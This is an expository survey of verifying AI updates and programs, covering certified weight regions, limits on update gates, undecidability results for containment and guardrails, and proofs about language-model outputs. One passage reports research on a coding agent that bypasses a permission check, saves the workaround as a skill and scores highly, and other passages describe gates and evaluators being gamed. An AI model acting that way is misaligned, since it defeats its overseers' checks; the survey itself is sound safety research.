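The box can be too small for the network to learn a new task. In one test, a small network learned to recognise some handwritten digits, then had to learn others without forgetting the first ones. With the basic method, its accuracy on the second task was only 20%. It averaged 73% when the researchers used a little data from the second task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. Without such data, the best average was 39%. An engineer who knows what kind of update is coming can therefore certify a much more useful region.

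Interval bounds also get looser with depth, and a change in an early layer affects everything after it. The optimiser therefore tends to give the early layers very narrow intervals, which almost freezes them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only a final linear layer in their experiments with a larger image network and with language models. Their method often matched ordinary methods for preventing forgetting, but they did not certify changes to a whole language model.

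*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where the region must contain only policies that choose safe actions in the states covered by the specification. A company that relies on a model updated by another company may not be able to see the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within a stated limit, such as a maximum norm, without revealing the weights. Such a proof shows only that the change is within the limit, so a separate argument is needed to show that a change of that size is safe. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) instead checks learned updates on each call to the deployed network, with the original version as a fallback.

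### A gate that must keep accepting updates

A gate that uses tests will sometimes accept a bad update. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep the total risk finite while useful updates continue without end. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th update if it is unsafe, and let $\text{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. The two requirements are

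$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite even if every proposal is unsafe. The second excludes gates that eventually stop accepting anything.

Scrivens considers gates that classify an update from a few measured features. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of those features for safe and unsafe updates, and let $A$ be the set of feature values that the gate accepts. The theorem assumes that the distributions overlap, so that any set of values with some chance of containing a safe update also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. Hölder's inequality then gives, for any $\alpha > 1$,

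$$\text{TPR} = \int_A \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\, dP^- \;\le\; \left(\int \Big(\frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\Big)^{\alpha} dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} \delta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha} = C\,\delta^{\beta},$$

where $\beta = (\alpha - 1)/\alpha$ and $C$ depends on how different the two distributions are. Reducing the risk $\delta$ therefore forces down the share of safe updates that the gate can accept.

For example, suppose the features are a single number that follows a normal distribution for each kind of update, with equal spread and a separation of one standard deviation between the means. With $\alpha = 3$, the bound is $\text{TPR} \le 2.72\,\delta^{2/3}$. If the permitted risk at step $n$ is $0.01/n^2$, the total risk is at most 0.016, but the true positive rates add up to at most 0.45. The gate would therefore accept fewer than one update on average, even if it received endless proposals and all of them were safe.

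The theorem applies when the permitted risk falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$, the distributions are stable, and $C$ is finite for some $\alpha > p/(p-1)$. If the risk falls more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, the total risk can still be finite while the best classifier keeps accepting safe updates indefinitely. Scrivens lists other exceptions, including features that perfectly separate safe from unsafe updates, a finite set of possible updates, and updates confined in advance to a verified region.

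A sound verifier avoids the bound because its $\delta_n$ is always zero. Scrivens uses the ball of radius $m/L$ as an example and concludes that gates for self-improving systems should verify updates instead of classifying them. But a ball is also a rule that accepts some weights and rejects others. It escapes the theorem because it contains safe updates and no unsafe ones, and the overlap assumption rules out any such region. The theorem therefore limits gates whose measurements leave safe and unsafe updates mixed together, whether or not they are called classifiers.

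A gate could also meet the requirement of endless useful updates while the weights stayed within 0.004 of where they started. To move them further, an engineer has to repeat the work of verification at a new centre and measure the margin there.

### The million-update comparison

For a fixed number of updates, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier could achieve. If there are $N$ updates, the $\delta_n$ add up to at most $B$, and the features follow normal distributions with separation $\Delta$, the expected number of safe updates accepted is at most

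$$U^* = N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. In the headline case there are a million updates, a risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1. Each update may then have a risk of one in a million, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.000001)$ is about −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and $\Phi(-3.75)$ is about 0.000087, so the classifier accepts at most 87 of a million safe updates. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a verifier, which assumes that the verifier accepts half of all safe updates.

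The result depends heavily on the separation:

| Separation | Most safe updates a classifier can accept, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | about 226,000 |
| 4.75 | about 500,000 |

At a separation of 4, the verifier's advantage shrinks from a factor of about 5,700 to 2.2. It shrinks further at the acceptance rates Scrivens measured for verifiers, 35% in one test and 29% in another. The comparison therefore can't show that verification is thousands of times better in general. An engineer first has to measure how well the available tests separate safe updates from unsafe ones.

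Scrivens reports measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems. If those are typical, classifiers are nearly useless over a million updates at this level of risk. At a fixed separation, the share of safe updates a classifier can accept also falls as the number of updates grows. With a separation of 4 and a risk budget of 1, that share is at most 95% for a hundred updates, 23% for a million and 2.3% for a billion. For a product that gets a few updates a year, a good classifier may be enough.

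### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens also tested a ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The updates changed only 147,456 parameters that had been added to the model. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and 92 of the 100 outside it were also safe.

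This is weak evidence for the radius formula. The margin was 16.31 and the estimated Lipschitz constant was 0.168, which gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens used 2.53, because the experiment capped the radius at half the norm of the starting parameters. Inside that ball, perplexity rose by at most about 0.05, so the test never came near the limit. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the ball's center. If any of them were within the uncapped radius of about 97, the estimated constant was too small.

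The constant came from random samples multiplied by a safety factor of five, so it isn't a proven bound. A proven bound for a model of GPT-2's size gave a radius of only 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 training steps. For a model with seven billion parameters, the limit was 2.3 steps. Perplexity is also a poor measure of safety, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous instructions.

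### When no automatic gate can be right every time

Scrivens assumes that a check with enough computation could determine whether an update is safe. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) examine gates that must decide whether one program is better than another. They call a gate sound if it never accepts a non-improvement, and complete if it never rejects an improvement. They prove that no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs.

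In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. Let the current program $p$ output 0. Now propose a program $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ and does the opposite of what the gate's answer implies:

- If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement.

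The gate is wrong either way. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The result is close to Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that only have to find one improvement among a series of proposals, and to randomized gates that err at most a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad proposal harder to construct, but that proposal still exists. The main theorems have been checked in Lean.

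The theorem concerns agents that run arbitrary code and scores that depend on behaviour over unlimited time. It doesn't apply to the properties in VNN-COMP, because an ordinary feed-forward network always finishes its computation. It also doesn't rule out gates that consult a person.

Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for a score that measures what a program does within the limit. Suppose the gate considers at most 100 proposals and runs each for at most an hour. It can run them all and reliably find one that scores better in its hour, if there is one. The self-referring program is no longer a counterexample because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the hour it is allowed.

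But the true score can still fall at every step. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each update makes one task fast and makes the program fail at another. With ten tasks that the first program solves slowly, the series goes like this:

| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
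| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the time-limited score rises from 0 to 5, even though the true score falls from 10 to 5. No program in the series tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here but not failures that take longer than the new limit to appear.

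A gate can also miss changes that don't involve the weights. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and gets a high score for the task. Later versions may learn the same shortcut. If the system also updates its evaluator using outputs the evaluator has approved, the evaluator's blind spots can grow. The gate therefore has to cover saved skills, tools and the evaluator as well as the network.

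### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it proves that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If its proof system is sound and its assumptions about the world are true, it never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected utility.

Moser and colleagues show that, in their model, any sound gate that requires proofs misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but no computer can list all the true improvements. A new program may improve on an old one because the old one never stops, which no finite run can confirm.

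Approving a successor is harder when the successor will also act on its own proofs. Suppose an agent uses proof system $T$ and wants to approve a successor that takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. The agent would like to infer that the successor's actions will be safe because whatever $T$ proves is true, but Löb's theorem blocks this inference. If $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true", then $T$ can also prove $S$. A consistent system therefore can't prove this conditional for every statement, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones.

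Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but after many generations little of the original proof system may remain. The obstacle matters when nobody can predict the successor's actions and the argument for safety depends on how it will choose them. It doesn't affect a gate that checks a particular network against a particular property, because the proof concerns the network's outputs and doesn't rely on its reasoning.

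### How regulators treat updates

Regulators avoid some of these problems by restricting which updates are allowed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, but not systems that keep learning in flight. Freezing a model keeps its weights the same as those covered by the evidence for approval, but a known fault stays in service until a corrected model is approved.

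The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers seek approval for changes in advance. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without filing a new application. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using certified weight regions as evidence for this kind of approval.

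A change plan, like a certified region, sets limits before anyone knows the final weights. But the plan can rely on tests of each new version, and those tests can miss harmful updates. Suppose a manufacturer proposes four updates a year to a medical device for ten years, and the tests miss 1% of harmful updates. Even if all 40 proposals were harmful, the expected number released would be 0.4. If a system proposed a thousand updates a day, the same tests could let through ten harmful ones daily. An error rate that is tolerable for occasional medical updates may therefore be far too high for a system that continually modifies itself.

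## What no fixed set of rules can decide

No checker can judge all programs without making mistakes. One that could would remove the risk that tests let bad updates through. Alan Turing first proved this limit on checkers in 1936, and the theorem of Moser and colleagues about update gates is a recent version of it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

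The proof works like the one about update gates. If a program $D$ could decide whether any given program stops, someone could write a program $P$ that runs $D$ on $P$'s own code. $P$ would loop forever if $D$ outputs "stops" and stop if $D$ outputs "runs forever", so $D$ would be wrong about $P$ in both cases.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that a program never stops, because running that method alongside the program would solve the halting problem.

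In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program never prints the password. For any program $M$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ with its output discarded and then prints the password. The new program never prints the password exactly when $M$ runs forever, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

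### A program that does harm if another program stops

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this construction to AI. They defined containment as a procedure that lets a program run if and only if it will not harm humans. Their program HaltHarm runs any given program on a given input, then calls an operation named HarmHumans. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when the given program halts, so no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether a program will do harm.

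To apply their argument about programs to a superintelligent machine, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that even in the best case, people will still be wrong a small fraction of the time when they judge whether a machine is harmful.

A checker can still avoid approving any harmful program if its proofs are sound and it refuses every program it can't prove harmless. Its only errors will then be refusals of harmless programs, and the theorem guarantees that there will be some.

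The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected that a problem with no general solution for all programs may still be solvable for a particular one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that problems like epidemics and climate change rule out such restrictions. They do not prove this second claim, although their answer to the objection depends on it.

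### Where the limit begins to apply

A feed-forward network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that if its input has $L$ bits, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs. Verifying such a network is therefore always decidable, though it can be very slow. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, which at 32 bits each makes $2^{160}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{48}$. Nobody could run them all, but branch and bound settles the benchmark's properties without trying them one by one.

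Loops, memory and code execution change this. A language model computes each token (a word or piece of a word) with a fixed calculation. Software then adds the token to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that the model will ever produce that token, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent runs the model in an outer loop, keeps notes it can reread, and can often write and run code. If nothing limits its time and memory, it can carry out HaltHarm's instructions to run a given program and delete the database when the program finishes.

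The theorem requires unlimited memory. A real computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so without new input it must stop or start repeating itself within $2^m$ steps. A checker could determine which by running it for that many steps, but with only 300 bits this could take about $10^{90}$ steps.

### What evidence can confirm

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what a gatekeeper can establish about programs that an AI assistant submits. The gatekeeper may read the code and take as long as it needs, but it must back each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. For each of three rules, the table shows whether a system of certificates can cover every violation, and whether one can cover every case of compliance, without certifying any false verdicts.

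| Rule | All violations? | All compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no |
| Publish the same things whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

For the first rule, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe. Anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. If every safe program also had a certificate, then "run $M$, then open the safe" would have one whenever $M$ never stops, and that certificate would confirm that $M$ runs forever.

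For the second rule, Pérez-Acle considers a secret that is either 0 or 1 and an observer who sees what the program publishes but not when. If the program publishes "yes" for one value and "no" for the other, the leak is obvious. But a program can also leak by publishing "yes" for one value and nothing for the other, and the observer can't tell whether a program that has published nothing will publish something later. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because the reports for the two values may match so far and differ later.

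The third rule is a liveness property, like the robot's eventual delivery of its load, so a delay, however long, doesn't prove a violation. Watching the system can't confirm compliance either, because an answer to today's request doesn't show that tomorrow's will get one.

Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover a whole category of behaviour only if a finite record is enough to show that a program belongs to it and nothing the program does later can change that. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never does X" and "always eventually does X" do not. Someone writing rules for programs can sometimes choose a requirement that meets it.

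Many programs are easy to certify even for rules marked "no" in the table. For example, a program with no instruction for opening the safe obviously complies with the first rule. In a test of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, sound methods certified 98.2% for safety and made no mistakes. But every sound set of rules fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so sound rules can't supply it, and the program keeps searching forever without opening the safe.

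### The Goldbach program

Some programs that are hard to certify are short and have nothing to do with certificates:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        open the safe
```

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program will pass any feasible test. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program built on the false claim that every square is below a million failed at step 1,001.

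As of early December 2026, Goldbach's conjecture is still open. The Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement in September: every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. These numbers can be primes, but they can also be composites such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3), so the proof doesn't settle the conjecture.

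A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify the program above, and such a proof may come soon. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, and on a human proof that followed. Pérez-Acle's theorem guarantees that any fixed set of rules fails to certify some safe programs, but not that this program is one of them.

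### What a time limit restores, and its price

If the rule becomes "do not open the safe within $T$ steps", a checker can decide every case by running the program for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker returns on that program well before $T$ steps is wrong.

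Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that stopped halfway and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time about the programs written to defeat them. A checker that reads code can therefore be fast and sound only if it sometimes returns "unknown", as incomplete network verifiers do.

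Such programs may be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever opened the safe, and those usually opened it early. At the longest length, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length.

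Longer tests helped less with secrecy. With 64 or more steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and adding steps did not lower this share. These programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so wherever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other.

Random strings of instructions are a poor model of what an AI system or an attacker would write, so these rates shouldn't be applied to deployed agents. The rates do show that the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble with an average program.

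### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper rarely has to classify every program. It has to admit the programs that people need and refuse the forbidden ones, and it may do either with the rest. Let $O$ be the set of programs it must admit and $P$ the set of all permitted programs. It needs a checkable set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Such a set often exists. If users only need programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise those by their two instructions and refuse everything else. Similarly, the Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small programs extending its core only if it can prove them safe. The guarantee fails if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, because then $A$ would have to equal $P$.

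A simple list of permitted machines can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle counted all possible machines with three to five states and admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. The resulting list contained 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### A theorem about guardrails

Guardrails are rules and filters meant to keep an AI system from fulfilling harmful requests. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof about them by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, the proof implies that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) first set out the argument, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version in May 2026.

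The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of checkable rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin about the length of programs. For a blocked prompt $x$ and a number $n$, the statement is:

$$\text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so all but finitely many of them need a program longer than $n$ bits. A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof that it needs more than $n$ bits. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, plus 20 to write down $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. If it ever found such a proof, a program of 10,020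 bits would output a prompt that had been proved to need more than a million. A sound checker therefore never accepts a proof that a particular prompt needs more than a million bits.

This is a valid result about program length, but it doesn't show that any prompt gets past a filter. Vassilev takes $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy blocks, so the system blocks every prompt the theorem covers by definition. The search program must also be able to list that set.

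A filter that blocks every prompt makes the gap obvious. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, and for most of them no checker can prove that only a long program outputs them. The theorem holds for this filter even though no prompt gets through. A filter that allows only 100 approved, harmless questions is equally secure and slightly more useful.

NIST's conclusion follows only with the further premise that no program can separate all the harmful prompts from the harmless ones that the system has to answer. "Harmful" must depend on what the system would do with the prompt, because if it meant "blocked by the filter", no harmful prompt could get through. Pérez-Acle's condition for gatekeepers is also about whether such a program exists, and Vassilev doesn't prove that none does.

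For some systems, no filter can block every harmful prompt and allow every harmless one. Suppose an agent runs any program in a prompt without a time limit. The prompt "Run this program, then delete the files" is harmless exactly when the program never stops, so a perfect filter would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. With a time limit, a perfect filter exists, but it may take as long as running the program.

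Vassilev also gives a version for systems that accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Such a system has finitely many possible prompts, so a table of correct verdicts exists, though it would be far too large to build. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, but in one case of the proof, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as satisfying the theorem.

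NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. This advice is sound even without the theorem. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time, and those tests are much better evidence for the advice than the theorem is.

### Building only what comes with a proof

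Undecidability limits what a checker can establish about arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose to build only programs whose safety they can prove. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with a finite set of components and proved ways of combining them, which can still produce infinitely many systems. They present their argument as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI.

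Melo and colleagues describe two mechanisms. One is a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a fixed output that passes. This guarantees that every output passes, however the network was trained, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want. The other is a step counter that forces an agent to stop.

The rules for combining components need proofs too. One component may be allowed to read a private file and another to post text on a website. Each can be harmless alone, but an agent that passes text from the first to the second publishes the file.

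Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system always stops, its other properties become decidable. This holds when the number of possible inputs is finite. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for unlimited inputs. Take any program $M$ and define

$$q(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ stops within } n \text{ steps,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The program $q$ always stops because it runs $M$ for at most $n$ steps. But it outputs 0 on every input exactly when $M$ runs forever, so no checker can decide in every case whether such a program always outputs 0. The designer has to limit the inputs as well as the running time, or prove the property for the particular program.

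### What the restriction costs

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no system can be both general and provably safe. The paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes some safe programs unsafe, then under a few further conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change its safety. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "has the same safety status after the update". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

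The conclusion doesn't follow, because a theorem about the set of all programs need not apply to the versions of one system. For example, a steering controller might keep retraining but always end in the same projection layer, which keeps its output between −0.5 and 0.5. Its behaviour can change forever, but one proof about that layer shows that every version stays within those bounds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if the permitted updates are restricted, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement, so the remaining disagreement is about how much it loses.

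Some rules can be enforced on every program without changing how compliant programs behave. For example, a guard around a program can make the instruction "open the safe" do nothing. Every guarded program is provably safe, and a program that was already safe behaves exactly as before. Proving that the guarded Goldbach program is safe doesn't require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle's secrecy rule can be enforced in a similar way, by running the program with 0 in place of the real secret. A program that already complied will publish the same things. Pérez-Acle's theorem still holds, because it concerns judging programs without changing them.

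When the rule is that every request must get an answer, any checkable list of programs that obey it leaves out some tasks entirely, however the programs are rewritten. Suppose the programs on the list are $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and each always answers with a number. Consider a new program that, on input $n$, runs $p_n$ on $n$ and adds 1. It also always answers, but its answer on input $n$ differs from that of $p_n$, so no program on the list does the same task.

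The tasks left out need not matter in practice. Melo and colleagues give the example of a limit of $2^{80}$ steps, which would take about 38 million years to reach at a billion steps a second. This limit excludes only tasks that would take too long for anyone to finish. It also makes verification no easier, since running a program to the limit would take just as long. A limit short enough for exhaustive checking would exclude useful work.

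Gumbau Mezquita's second objection to Melo and colleagues is that a checker can decide whether a system is safe on one fixed finite machine, but no algorithm can decide such questions for all finite machines at once. This is correct, but it again rules out only a method that works for every case. A particular property can still be proved for networks of every size, as in the proof about the projection layer.

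The paper also claims that any verifier that finishes can examine only finitely many inputs, so a system can always misbehave on the others. This is true of testing but not of a verifier that analyzes the code. For example, a one-line proof shows that $\max(0, 2x+1)$ is at most 3 for all of the infinitely many values of $x$ between 0 and 1.

Gumbau Mezquita is more convincing on the drawbacks of particular safeguards. An agent that must prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long to find or check. One that plans only a few steps ahead can miss later consequences, and one with no connection to the outside world can't act on it.

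These drawbacks are greatest when harm does not correspond to a recognisable instruction. No real programming language has an operation called HarmHumans. Whether an ordinary operation such as sending an email does harm depends on who reads the email and what they do next. An engineer can prove that an agent writes only to addresses on an approved list, but that agent can't reply to a new customer and can still send an approved colleague a false invoice.

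## Proving and enforcing limits on language-model agents

A list of approved addresses constrains the software around a language model without changing the model. A proof about the model itself would hold wherever the model ran, even on the computer of someone who had downloaded the weights and removed every filter. So far, researchers have proved such limits only for toy models or very short responses. Most guarantees about agents come instead from programs that check each action before it takes effect.

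### Why bound propagation works poorly on text

Bound propagation starts from a continuous set of inputs, such as every image within 2/255 of a photograph, but a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens. A tool can define a box around the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network, but almost no point in the box corresponds to text, and a paraphrase of the prompt may lie far outside it.

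Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between meanings. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "Pay the invoice" and "Settle the bill" share only the word "the" and ask for the same thing. Local robustness requires the same answer for all nearby inputs. If distance is measured by how many words differ, that requirement would be wrong for the first pair and would not cover the second.

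A language model's output is also hard to verify. A classifier computes its scores once, whereas software picks each token of a language model's response at random, using probabilities that the model computes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{160}$ possible responses of 32 tokens, and nearly all have a probability slightly above zero. The claim "the model never outputs a password" is therefore usually false, strictly speaking, and it is more useful to ask how probable such an output is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) points out that existing verifiers are built for deterministic networks and can't handle random choices repeated over many steps.

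### Proofs built from an explanation of the model

Some researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an explanation to shorten a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The proof sets a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs, but does not guarantee a correct answer on every input.

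The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, and would be impractical for longer inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation of how the model works. Each model's one attention layer gives every number in the input a weight and mixes their contributions in proportion. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number dominates, and the layer copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is correct on certain simple inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it is also correct on the more varied inputs that combine them. Checking only the simple inputs took about four million times fewer operations.

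| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with related terms bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Like interval arithmetic, the shorter proofs lose accuracy because they bound parts of the model separately and add up worst cases that can't occur together. The last two rows differ only in how they treat two terms that depend on the same number. Moving the shared part into one term before bounding them doubles the result with no noticeable increase in computation.

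Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no pattern are a harder obstacle. They could approximate one product of several matrices by a very simple matrix with little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless. The real errors don't combine that way, but nobody has a short argument for why.

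Later work has improved the method without removing this obstacle. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length for networks that compute operations from group theory. People had to write all of these proofs by hand, so the paper sets out a recipe that starts from a crosscoder. This is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. If the description is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ in one layer, then in the next layer

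$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $e_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. With $K_l = 2$ and a new error of 0.01 in each of ten layers, the bound reaches about 10. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the recipe gave informative bounds within a single layer but not for the whole model. For now, such proofs may be more useful for grading explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them. An explanation that fits the network better should give a tighter or shorter proof.

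### Bounds on the probability of a bad response

Wadhwa and colleagues take a single prompt and a checking program that passes or fails each complete response. Their verifier bounds the probability that the model's response passes:

1. It runs the model on the prompt to get the probability of every possible first token.
2. It picks the most probable response that it has not yet settled. If that response is unfinished, it runs the model again to get the probabilities of the next token. If it is complete, the checker passes or fails it.
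3. The total probability of the responses that passed is a lower bound. One minus the total for those that failed is an upper bound.

Suppose the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.65, those that failed have 0.15, and the remaining 0.20 is unsettled. The probability of a pass is then between 0.65 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so they can already certify this one as risky. The procedure is branch and bound, but it splits on the beginnings of responses instead of ReLU signs, and its bounds remain sound if it stops early.

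The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks, with 300 prompts per task and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Most prompts took about two minutes. For Llama-3.3-70B on a task about toxic text, the method certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. Random sampling with the same budget certified 34 as risky and left 266 undecided, partly because a repeated response adds no information. Up to a tenth of the responses to a prompt certified as safe may still fail.

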